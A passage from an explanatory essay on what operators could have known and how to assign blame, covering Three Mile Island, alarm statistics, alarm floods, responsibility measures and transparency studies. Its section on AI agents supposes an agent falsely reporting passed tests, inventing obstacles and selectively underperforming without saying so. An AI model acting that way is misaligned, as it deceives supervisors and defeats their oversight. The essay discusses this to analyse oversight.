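| The pipe below the valve reached 285°F | One procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve | The pipe usually ran hot because of a small leak, and the valve had just opened normally |
| Reactor pressure fell while the water level in the pressurizer, the tank below the valve, rose | Water was escaping, and later boiling in the reactor | The system had plenty of water, perhaps too much |
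| An alarm at 4:11 signalled high water in the containment building's sump | A leak or break in the system | One operator did not know where the water had come from |
| The containment building grew hotter and its pressure rose | Steam was escaping into it | The crew turned on cooling equipment and fans without identifying a leak |
| The reactor coolant pumps shook violently after 5:00 | They were pumping steam along with water | The shaking might damage the pumps or pipes |

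The pipe temperature was the most specific clue, but earlier high readings made it hard to interpret. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, testified that readings of around 200°F had occurred before the accident. He recalled about 230°F on the morning of the accident and attributed it to heat left over from the valve's normal opening. That explanation was reasonable at first but became less convincing the longer the pipe stayed hot.

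The crew's training made the pressure and water level harder to interpret. Their instructors had taught them to keep the system from filling completely with water, because the pressure would then be difficult to control. When they saw the level rise, they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The Commission held that the falling pressure and constant temperature should have clearly alerted them to a loss of coolant. It also found that their training had not prepared them for the accident and had helped make it worse.

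The model can accommodate both findings, though they seem to conflict. A perfect reasoner could probably have known from the combined instrument readings that the system was losing water, so the crew has no defence under Corollary 2. But the deductions the crew had learned led them to the opposite conclusion. They later said they had never met this combination of events in the plant or in simulator training.

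In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan describes supervising the shift at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in September 1977, when a loss of water to the steam generator led to a relief valve staying open in almost the same way as it later did at Three Mile Island. The industry therefore had the information 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, but the crew on duty there could have learned it only if someone had passed it on.

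They could also have acted without being sure. Closing a backup valve from the control room would have stopped the leak. They did not close it until 6:22, perhaps partly because of a question or suggestion from someone new to the problem. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, also testified that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. Operators may need less information to know how to prevent an accident than to know exactly what has gone wrong.

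### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and how it responds to commands. Researchers use the term "mode confusion" when an operator thinks the machine is in one mode but it is in another. The operator may then give a command that would be right in the supposed mode and get an unexpected, sometimes dangerous, result. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu reviewed the use of mathematical proof to evaluate how people interact with automation, and they list searching for potential mode confusion as one of its applications.

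Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed one such method. It begins with a model of all the machine's modes and the events that switch it between them. The analyst then identifies which modes the operator must tell apart to do the task, and which events the interface makes visible. The last part is a user model, which describes how an operator who has learned from the manual would keep track of the machine's mode.

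Suppose the reactor's computer has two modes. In automatic mode it adjusts the cooling valve, and in hold mode it leaves the valve where it is. The operator must be able to tell them apart, because in hold mode nothing is controlling the temperature. A button switches between them. The computer also goes into hold mode by itself if a sensor gives an implausible reading, but the manual doesn't mention this. The panel shows the same "controller on" light in both modes.

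The analyst runs the machine model and the user model side by side and checks every possible sequence of events. Both start in automatic mode. When a sensor fails, the machine goes into hold mode, while the user model stays in automatic because nothing visible has happened. Degani and Heymann call this mismatch an error state. If the operator then presses the button to put the machine on hold, the machine returns to automatic while the user model moves to hold. The method also finds mode changes that the operator could make but has not learned about, and ones that the operator expects but the machine will not make.

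An interface does not have to show every internal difference. For example, if the computer alternated between two sensors and the machine behaved the same with either, the operator would not need to know which was in use. In later work, Degani and Heymann addressed how to generate an adequate interface automatically from a model of the machine. Moses and Shamo likewise do not recommend a new indicator for every fact.

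Because the user model keeps track of earlier events, the method can represent an operator's memory, which Moses and Shamo's version of the Therac-25 cannot. The method can also help locate the fault. If no user model an analyst could write for that interface would stay in step with the machine, the interface is missing information. If a different user model would stay in step, the information was there, and the problem lies in what the operator had learned. That may still be the manufacturer's doing, as it was when Boeing left a flight-control system out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual.

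A proof covers only the model the analyst has written down. *Verification of User Interface Software* (Harrison, Masci and colleagues, 2017) applies formal methods to the user interfaces of programmable medical devices, and the first challenge it addresses is how to validate the model. The Therac-25 model omits an error message, so an investigator who relied on the model alone would not learn that the operator had seen any sign of trouble.

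### Attention, time and faulty displays

Both methods assume that the operator takes in whatever the interface shows. At Three Mile Island, two lights indicated that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and the Commission could not establish why the crew missed the other. No one discovered the closed valves for eight minutes. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it shows that operators can miss information displayed on the panel in front of them.

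Moses and Shamo also assume that the operator draws every available conclusion immediately. Limiting the operator to one round of deduction keeps the reasoning simple, but it does not account for the time reasoning takes or for other demands on the operator. An operator who can easily make a deduction during a quiet shift may be unable to make it when more than 100 alarms go off within minutes, as they did at Three Mile Island. An analyst could add time limits to the model, but the figures would have to come from experiments with people.

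Trust in the instruments is harder to represent. Moses and Shamo's analysis of the Therac-25 assumes that the device operates as designed, which excludes hardware faults. If the set of runs included every conceivable fault, almost any reading would be compatible with both safety and danger, since a warning light might be off because its bulb is dead. An analyst could then prove, after nearly any accident, that the operator could not have known of the danger. But if the set leaves out faults that do occur, the analyst will overstate what operators could have known.

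The crew at Three Mile Island trusted the lamp too much and the pipe temperature too little. That afternoon, hydrogen exploded inside the containment building, and a chart in the control room recorded a brief pressure rise of 28 pounds per square inch. Michael Ross, who was supervising the operators, examined the chart within a minute or two and thought the instrument might have malfunctioned, and nobody recognized the explosion until late the next day.

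Operators usually have to judge how likely an instrument is to be wrong, but the logic of indistinguishable states does not represent likelihoods. If a pipe often reads 200°F, a reading of 200°F is weak evidence of an open valve, while a reading of 285°F is much stronger evidence. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for such differences by assigning a probability to each situation the person considers possible.

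## What an alert lets an operator know

An alarm is evidence of a fault, and three numbers determine how strong that evidence is. The hit rate is the proportion of faults that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the proportion of fault-free occasions on which it sounds. The base rate is how often the fault is present.

### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose the control room for the chemical reactor has an automatic alarm that tests the cooling pump once an hour. The pump is failing in 1 test out of 1,000. The alarm sounds in 95 percent of tests when the pump is failing and in 5 percent of tests when it is healthy.

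In 100,000 tests, the pump is failing in 100, and the alarm sounds in 95 of those. It also sounds in 4,995 of the 99,900 tests in which nothing is wrong. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are therefore true, which is slightly under 2 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly. If b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(fault | alarm) = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f) = 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.04995) ≈ 0.019

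The probability that an alarm is true depends much more here on the false-alarm rate than on the 95 percent hit rate, which is easily mistaken for that probability. Even if the system caught every fault, only 2 percent of alarms would be true, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would make about half of them true. The operator learns more from silence, which leaves a chance of only about 1 in 19,000 that the pump is failing.

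Designers accept many false alarms because a missed fault may be disastrous. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, they usually set alarm thresholds so low that the slightest deviation from normal triggers a warning. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms, which signal an emergency that does not happen, from nuisance alarms, which annoy operators because they do not reflect the context. Small fluctuations and closely linked equipment can both cause nuisance alarms.

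### What an operator who ignores an alarm knew

Suppose the pump alarm sounds, the operator silences it and carries on, and this time the pump is failing. The operator does not know this, because a false alarm was far more likely. But an operator familiar with the alarm's record would know that the chance of a fault had risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 54.

Whether that was enough to require action depends on how bad a missed fault would be compared with the burden of checking. If a check always finds the fault in time, it is worth making whenever an undetected fault would be more than 54 times as bad as making the check. The risk of scalding a technician easily justifies a check, but the risk of spoiling a cheap batch might not. "It's nearly always a false alarm" is therefore a poor excuse when the possible harm is serious, but a better one when checking would take the operator away from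 other dangers. An operator with forty such alarms would hear about two an hour, and spending fifteen minutes investigating each would take up half the shift.

Other evidence can sharply change the probability of a fault. Suppose the cooling valve is at 90 percent on a cool day, and this reading is twenty times more likely if the pump is failing than if it is healthy. Together with the alarm, the reading raises the probability to about 28 percent.

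After an accident, everyone knows that the alarm was true. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion through a trader's unauthorized dealing in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and two other senior managers resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether those resignations were justified, since anti-fraud systems produce many false warnings. Answering that requires knowing how many similar warnings had been false and how this one differed from them.

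One proposed score measures how reasonable a past action was. The analyst works out the probabilities that a perfectly rational person would have assigned with the operator's information, then uses them to calculate the expected benefit of each possible action. If U is the expected benefit of the action taken and U* is that of the best action available, the score is e^U / e^(U*). The best action scores 1, and a much worse one scores close to 0.

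In their example, a system warns that an item is a genuine signal. Such signals make up 20 percent of cases, and the warning alone would raise the probability to a little over 70 percent. But the person's own observation strongly suggests that it is not a signal, and combining the two gives a probability of 8 percent. A correct decision earns 10 points, a false acceptance loses 10 and a missed signal loses 20. Ignoring the warning has an expected value of 7.6 points, against −8.4 for following it, so the decision to ignore it scores 1, meaning entirely reasonable, even though the signal turns out to be real.

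By the same arithmetic, following the warning would have been the better choice if the penalty for a missed signal had been more than 220 points. Investigators using the score must therefore determine how bad each outcome was before they can judge the operator. The scores of second-best actions also depend on the units. Measuring every payoff in cents instead of dollars would move these scores much closer to zero without changing the decision.

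The score compares the action with what an ideal reasoner could have concluded, which is a demanding version of attainable awareness. It doesn't measure actual awareness, so someone who ignored the warning out of boredom would get the same perfect score as someone who ignored it after weighing the evidence.

### How people respond to false alarms

Frequent false alarms can make operators slower to respond and less likely to respond at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, only some of which were true. About 90 percent of the students roughly matched their response rate to the proportion of true alarms. The others tended to respond to every alarm or to none.

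Matching is an understandable habit but a poor strategy. If nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, either all of them are worth checking or none are. An operator who checks half of them will miss half of the true ones by chance. But matching is common, and as with other failures that competent operators share, the first place to look for the cause is the equipment.

Results from driving experiments are less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people looked for hazards in moving road scenes while a sound sometimes warned them. The system's only errors in the first experiment were missed hazards. In the second it also gave false alarms, and participants ignored the warnings regardless of how reliable they were. That fits the idea that false alarms reduce compliance, but some earlier studies had found that performance improved with reliability, and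 others had found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. One found that false alarms had an advantage, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

Imperfect warnings can still help. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers encountered an emergency vehicle three times, and those who received warnings moved out of its way faster than those who did not. Both groups improved with practice, but the gap between them widened with each encounter. Three encounters are few compared with the thousands of alarms a control-room operator may hear in a year.

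False alarms also take up attention. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that a warning can increase workload and worsen responses if it competes with another task for the same mental resources. An unreliable alarm may then interfere with the monitoring that lets the operator recognize a true alarm.

### Alarms that go unheard

An operator under load may fail to notice a clearly audible alarm, a failure known as inattentional deafness. Macdonald and Lavie (2011) showed people a cross on a screen. One group judged the color of its lines, which was easy, while the other had the harder task of detecting a slight difference in their length. On the last trial, a tone played through the participants' headphones as the cross appeared. In the group with the harder task, 79 percent did not notice the tone, significantly more than in the other group.

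Unlike those participants, who were not expecting a tone, pilots expect alarms, but they can miss them too. Dehais, Roy and Scannella (2019) had pilots fly a motion simulator while responding to alarm sounds, and in the difficult scenario the pilots missed more than half of them. Researchers have suggested inattentional deafness as one reason the crew of Air France Flight 447 did not respond to the stall warning.

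A recording may prove that an alarm sounded without proving that the operator was aware of it. An operator who did not hear the alarm had no more reason than before to suspect a fault. The operator may also have been unable to notice it, because people cannot choose to notice a sound while another task is absorbing their attention. An investigator would need to ask what that task was and whether the operator had good reason to be doing it.

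### Alarm floods

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than operators can deal with them. The best-known case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, an electrical storm that morning disrupted several of the refinery's units. Operators shut down all but one of the units in the neighbouring cracking plant.

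In that unit, a valve at the outlet of a vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Flammable liquid kept flowing into the vessel until it was full, then escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which was not designed for liquid. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded about five hours after the trouble began.

In roughly the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, about 25 a minute. At five seconds each, one person would have needed almost 23 minutes to read them all.

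In an alarm flood, one disturbance can set off dozens of alarms on connected equipment. Unlike the unreliable pump alarm, these may all be true, but most add little to what the operators already know and make it harder to find the few that would show them what to do.

HSE found that the excessive number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective and that the control-room screens gave no overview of the process. It also found poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The last finding leaves some room for criticizing decisions on the day, because stopping the unit required only recognizing that the plant was out of control, not identifying the blocked valve.

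Industry has since developed guidance on how many alarms an operator can handle. The main British guide is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191 and now in its fourth edition. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, wrote the guide with input from the regulator and first published it in 1999. Engineers often quote two benchmarks from earlier editions, an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

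The American counterpart is ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), the International Society of Automation's (ISA) revision of its 2009 standard. It uses similar figures and gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood. ISA has since begun another revision, and the American National Standards Institute's online store now labels the 2016 edition "historical".

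At Milford Haven, alarms arrived at about 25 times the post-upset benchmark rate. Such comparisons can help an investigator judge what an operator could have known. If the alarm rate was far above the benchmark, the crucial alarm's appearance in the list is weak evidence that the operator should have known about it. A rate below the benchmark is less conclusive, since even nine alarms may be too many for someone who is also handling an emergency by telephone.

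### Measuring the operator's share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of how much of an action is the operator's own contribution when the operator acts on an alert. The measure is based on information theory and starts from entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0.

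Let X be the operator's action and Y the alert system's output. When the operator makes the final choice, the operator's share of causal responsibility is

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

The denominator is the uncertainty about what the operator will do, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the alert sounded. If the operator always acts on an alert and never acts without one, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the operator's choices are unrelated to the alert, the share is 1.

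For an intermediate case, suppose an alert sounds half the time, and the operator acts 90 percent of the time when it sounds and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. The uncertainty about the action is 1 bit. Knowing whether the alert sounded reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47 percent.

A rational operator relies more on an alert system as it becomes more accurate, so the operator's share of responsibility falls. In the main numerical example, it drops below 20 percent once the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling signals from noise. The share rises again if the operator and the designers disagree about which errors are worse, because the operator then has a reason to overrule even an accurate system.

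People do not rely on such systems as much as the model recommends. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with the help of red or green signals from a classification system. For half of the students, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped heavily, which made the task hard. Each student did 100 trials with a system that caught 69 percent of the defective items and wrongly flagged 31 percent of the good ones, and 100 trials with a better system that caught 87 percent and wrongly flagged 13 percent.

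| Inspector's own ability | System's accuracy | Share if the inspector used the system optimally | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap was among weak inspectors with the accurate system. They overruled it too often and would have done better by following it every time. Their larger share of responsibility came partly from mistakes, so a high score on this measure does not necessarily mean the operator performed well.

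### Blamed for following the alert

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory stores milk in 30 containers. When a sensor indicates that one is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor malfunctions and reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk, and flushing it ruins the milk.

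Because true alerts are frequent, an alert is correct 99.975 percent of the time. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory, with 90 percent accuracy, whether a container was empty. Even when an operator thinks there is still milk inside, the alert is correct 99.775 percent of the time. Climbing up to look delays production at a cost of 750 shekels, while flushing a container that still holds milk costs about 5,040 on average. For an operator who suspects that milk remains, the expected cost is about 11 shekels for obeying the alert and about 748 for checking, so the best policy is always to obey. The alert then completely determines the action, so H(X | Y) and the operator's share of responsibility are both zero.

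The researchers described three incidents to five factory employees with different jobs. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert during a busy shift, and 2,000 litres of milk went to waste. The shift supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier, was away on another task. Among the participants, the control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor held him fully responsible, arguing that he could have called the absent supervisor. The finance manager, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed with the participating supervisor.

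In the third incident, the operator doubted an alert and went to check, but the alert was correct. Three of the five people asked still held him responsible for the cost of the delay, although most thought he had acted properly. Five people are too few to show how managers generally think, and the researchers call the answers anecdotal. Still, the answers show how an operator can be held responsible for a loss whether or not he checks an alert.

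The critics in the first incident had a better argument than the score of zero suggests. A full container of milk normally lasts four hours, so someone who knew it had been full half an hour earlier would have had strong reason to doubt the alert. The 99.975 percent figure is an average over all alerts, so it leaves that information out. The calculation also includes only two choices, obeying the alert or climbing the ladder, but a telephone call might have been quicker. Whether the operator should have called depends on whether he had any reason to suspect this alert was unusual.

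Douer and Meyer later acknowledged that the original measure cannot be calculated for a single past event, because it needs the distribution of actions over many occasions. The zero describes the best policy for handling alerts, not how much one operator contributed to one loss. For single events, they offer the reasonableness score and a second measure, which compares how much the operator's own observations and the system's information each shaped the probabilities behind the decision. In the example of the reasonably ignored warning, the person's share by the second measure was 79 percent.

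### Contribution is not blame

Even over many occasions, the original measure differs from the ordinary idea of a cause. The factory operator was causally responsible in the usual sense, because he pressed the button that ruined the milk and it would not have been ruined if he hadn't. The measure still gives him a score of zero because the alert made his action predictable.

The reverse problem arises when an operator's actions are hard to predict for bad reasons. Someone who ignored the alerts and tossed a coin to decide what to do would score 1, the same as an expert relying on better information. An operator who never responded to any alert might deserve the most blame but would have no score, because the action would be certain and the formula would divide zero by zero.

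The measure also leaves out what the operator believed and what the job required. An operator who remembered filling the container, was sure the alert was false and pressed the button anyway would be blameworthy, even if they had followed all the other alerts and so scored zero. For this reason, Douer and Meyer separate causal responsibility from role responsibility.

Operators may sense when they have little influence. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants left with one available action chose more accurately and quickly than the others. They felt less responsible but did not hold the system's developer any more responsible. Outsiders may still blame the operator. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blamed drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. In a self-driving car, an alert may also have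 legal force, because a demand to take over can change the driver's duties.

At the cheese factory, records showed that a sensor failed about once a month. Someone had decided that a single sensor could trigger the flushing of a container, or had at least allowed it. The measure attributes to the automation whatever the operator did not contribute, without dividing that share among the people who chose the sensors, maintained them or could have added a second one.

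## What explanations add to an operator's knowledge

An operator can learn from an alarm that something may be wrong, but not why an automated system is responding as it is or what it will do next. Designers try to provide this information through explanations. Experiments suggest that explanations often help people use automation well, but do less to help them catch its mistakes.

### Explanations at three levels

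Two frameworks sort explanations by the levels of situation awareness. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what an operator should be able to see about an "agent", such as a robot or a planning program. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasons and constraints, and level 3 covers the predicted outcome and how uncertain it is.

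*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) covers similar topics but starts from what a particular person needs to know for a task. Its framework also applies to AI systems that only classify or make predictions.

Suppose a delivery drone is due to fly straight to a clinic, but turns north.

| Level | Chen and colleagues' model | Sanneman and Shah's framework |
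|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drone is delivering to the clinic and turning north, with its battery at 60 percent | The drone is turning north. Its battery is at 60 percent, and its sensor reads a wind of 45 km/h |
| 2 | The headwind on the direct route would drain the battery below its 20 percent reserve | The same reason, together with the destination, because a goal helps explain an action |
| 3 | The drone should land with 25 percent, give or take 8 points | The drone should land with 25 percent. It would have flown direct in a wind below 30 km/h |

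With level 1 alone, the operator knows that the drone has turned but not whether to worry. The forecast in Chen and colleagues' column is that the drone may land with as little as 17 percent, below its reserve, which is a reason for concern. Chen and colleagues do not think an operator always needs every level. In an emergency, the proposed action and its likely result may be enough.

A skilled operator can sometimes work out level 3 from level 2. In Sanneman and Shah's example, an engineer monitoring a rover on another planet needs to know whether its battery will last through the drive to the next site and the scientific work there. The answer may follow from the battery level and the power each task requires, but such calculations are often too complex to do by hand in time. A forecast may therefore let a real operator conclude much more, even though, in Moses and Shamo's terms, it adds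 nothing to what a perfect reasoner knows.

Knowing about the machine is only part of situation awareness. The drone's operator could understand why it turned north without knowing that a helicopter was approaching from that direction. If the wind sensor is broken, the display will show the drone's real reason for turning, but that reason will be based on a false reading.

### Effects on awareness and workload

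Researchers call a display "transparent" if it shows how an automated system is working. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on such displays. Nine measured situation awareness, and some of these found an improvement while others found no effect. Only two of the 17 found that transparency increased workload. Twelve tested students or other people without expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

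*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes one of the clearer improvements, from an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues (2017). Participants watched for threats in a simulated environment while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Each person used four displays. One showed only basic information, and the other three cumulatively added reasons, then predictions, then uncertainty. Adding predictions improved participants' answers about what the robot would do next and why it was acting as it was. The effects were modest, and adding uncertainty brought no further gain.

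Comprehension improved when the explanations included predictions, so the levels of explanation do not correspond exactly to the levels of awareness. Perhaps people understand a reason better once they can see its consequences.

Some explanations add nothing because the operator already knows what they contain. In one experiment in the review, a robot's messages took the form "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left." Adding that the turn was meant to avoid a collision did not improve awareness. An explanation adds to knowledge only if it rules out something the operator still thought possible, and few people would have thought the robot was turning for any other reason.

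More information can also worsen operators' performance. Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed nuclear operators in three experiments. When the displays showed automatic activity beside the components involved, the operators responded faster and detected more process deviations. But when separate screens showed what a plant-wide automated system was doing, the operators detected fewer deviations and checked less of the system's information. The extra screens may have drawn attention away from the plant.

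In a study by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from a program that recommended route changes. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", and some saw both the reason and how old the information was. Adding the reason made participants less complacent in following the program and improved their route choices. Showing the information's age as well removed that benefit, perhaps because people did not know how to interpret it. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes from the start. The reasons then helped little and seemed to worsen performance among people who had rated themselves as prone to complacency.

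The evidence from professionals is encouraging but limited. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency affected awareness and task performance but not workload, according to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. More generally, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from a meta-analysis of ten studies that transparency improves performance on average.

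### When the automation is wrong

An average can also hide the cases that matter most to a supervisor, which *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports separately. In its experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. For half of the missions, participants also saw graphs of how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

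With the graphs, participants accepted correct advice more often and reached correct decisions faster. They did not reject wrong advice more often, even though they could have found the program's errors. For instance, if the program had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph. Participants also trusted the program more with the graphs, although it was no more reliable. Chen and colleagues had warned against expecting transparency to raise trust in every case, because seeing how an unreliable system works ought to lower it.

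About half of the participants also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 or 60 percent. They rejected more of the low-confidence advice, but they rejected good advice along with bad. Overall, they did no better than participants who had not seen the ratings.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a smaller experiment with results in the same direction. In eight trials where the automation recommended the worse manoeuvre, participants with a transparent display followed the recommendation 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent for those without one. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that transparency helped participants catch the errors.

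In the experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, letting 73 students ask for an explanation only when they wanted one made their decisions no more accurate than a fixed display did. They asked for more detail on 41 percent of missions, especially the ones they found difficult. A display can be confusing without looking difficult, and an operator who doesn't suspect an error has little reason to ask.

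In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the extra information from the recommendation it usually accompanies. Participants appeared to study the information more closely when they had no recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they had one. Much of its value may therefore come from helping people decide whether to accept advice, rather than from giving them an independent understanding of the problem.

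### Restricting the choices instead

Designers can also help a supervisor by removing options that the automation classifies as unsafe. Faas and colleagues did this in the drone experiment described earlier, where greyed-out buttons showed which actions the simulated AI had ruled out, but not why.

Participants left with a single action chose more accurately than the others, but felt less responsible and less knowledgeable. Leaving participants four or two actions instead of six did not improve accuracy. Accuracy therefore improved only when the supervisor had no real choice to make, which leaves the supervisor's purpose unclear.

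The last trial shows that people can feel responsible for an outcome without being responsible for it. Every available action led to a crash, so no participant could have prevented it, but having two or more actions to choose from instead of one still made participants feel more responsible.

Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could offer pseudo-choices, options that make no difference, so that supervisors go on feeling responsible. For example, all participants could reject every action on the screen, but doing so could not resolve the emergency, and they did it in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues argue that pseudo-choices should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight, such as those in the EU AI Act.

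### Reports from AI agents

People who supervise AI agents often learn nearly everything they know about the agents' work from explanations. For example, if an engineer asks an agent to repair a fault in a reactor's monitoring software, and the agent takes 300 steps, reading files, changing code and running tests, the engineer cannot follow them all.

A summary at the end gives the engineer level 1 information about what the agent did, but leaves out most of the steps. A reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its next action, may supply reasons, but it can run to many pages and may omit what actually determined the action. An approval request interrupts the work before a particular step, such as deleting old log files. The engineer learns what the agent is about to do, but whether the deletion is safe may depend on something the agent did 100 steps earlier.

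A more basic problem is that the agent itself produces all three. In the chemical plant, the valve reading comes from an instrument independent of the control program, so it would still be 90 percent if the program had misjudged the situation. But an agent could state that all the tests passed without having run them, and the engineer would see the same sentence either way. The engineer cannot distinguish these cases from the summary alone, just as the Therac-25's operators could not distinguish its two runs. Doing so requires evidence from outside the agent's account, such as a log kept by separate software or a fresh run of the tests.

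An agent's report could also hide poor work. For example, the agent might abandon a repair that was working and cite an obstacle that does not exist. It might also complete 16 percent of its assigned items on billing software but only 10 percent of equally hard ones on monitoring software, and never mention the difference in its reports.

A supervisor who relied on the report would have a false explanation for the lack of progress. The result of a single task would help little either. In these imaginary figures, the agent leaves 90 percent of items unfinished on monitoring software and 84 percent on billing software, so an unfinished item is only about 1.07 times as likely on monitoring software, where the agent is doing worse work. The difference becomes clear only over many comparable tasks. A supervisor could expose an invented obstacle by trying the abandoned solution, but that would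 use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

If an agent openly refused, the supervisor would at least know that the work was not getting done. Limits that the supervisor sets before an agent starts have the advantage of not depending on the agent's account.

### Whether an explanation transfers blame

Arguably, receiving an explanation makes people more answerable because it helps them meet the epistemic condition. If the drone's display shows only that it has turned north, the operator may have no way of knowing that the battery could run low. If the display also gives the forecast and the operator approves the route anyway, "I didn't know" is much less convincing, because the explanation has brought the danger within the operator's attainable awareness.

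The argument depends on the operator being able to use the explanation, which takes time. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. If this had been a real examination, the records would have shown that a qualified person had reviewed every grade. A student with a wrong grade might then have blamed the reviewer, who had barely had time to read the answer.

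Sanneman and Shah warn that people with too much else to do may miss an explanation or take in only part of it. Even a clear explanation can come too late. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, cite evidence that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking control. They also observe that responsibility ultimately stays with operators even as their involvement and understanding shrink. An explanation that the operator has no time to check makes this worse, because it leaves a record that the operator was informed.

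Suppose an agent sends its supervisor 40 approval requests an hour, and checking each one properly takes three minutes. The supervisor can check at most 20. Whoever set that pace could have predicted that half the requests would go through unexamined, and is a better candidate for blame than the supervisor when one of those requests causes harm.

A supervisor who lacks the time to check a request may still be able to refuse it, so lack of time does not excuse every approval. Approving the deletion of safety records without reading the request is hard to defend if waiting would have done no harm. It is easier to defend if refusing would have stopped urgent work, or if the employer penalized people who caused delays.

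A false explanation can leave an operator worse off than no explanation. An operator who is not told why an agent has stopped knows there is something to find out, but a plausible, invented obstacle removes the reason to look. The operator is then less to blame for missing the real cause, unless they had grounds to distrust the report.

Even when an explanation on the screen contains evidence of an error, as the graphs in the vehicle experiment did, it doesn't follow that the operator should have noticed the error. To judge this, an investigator could show the same explanation to other qualified people, with the same time limit and competing tasks but without revealing the outcome, and count how many catch the error.

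## How formal theories build knowledge into blame

Even if investigators established exactly what an operator knew, they would still need a way to judge blame from that knowledge. Computer scientists and logicians have proposed several precise rules for doing this, often with artificial agents in mind. The rules apply just as well to people, and some give opposite answers about the same operator.

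### Degree of responsibility and degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with causes. They describe a situation by a set of variables, such as whether a valve is open, and a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. Roughly, an action is a cause of an outcome if the outcome depended on it, or would have depended on it had a few other facts been different. The action's degree of responsibility is

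1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to be different. An action that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

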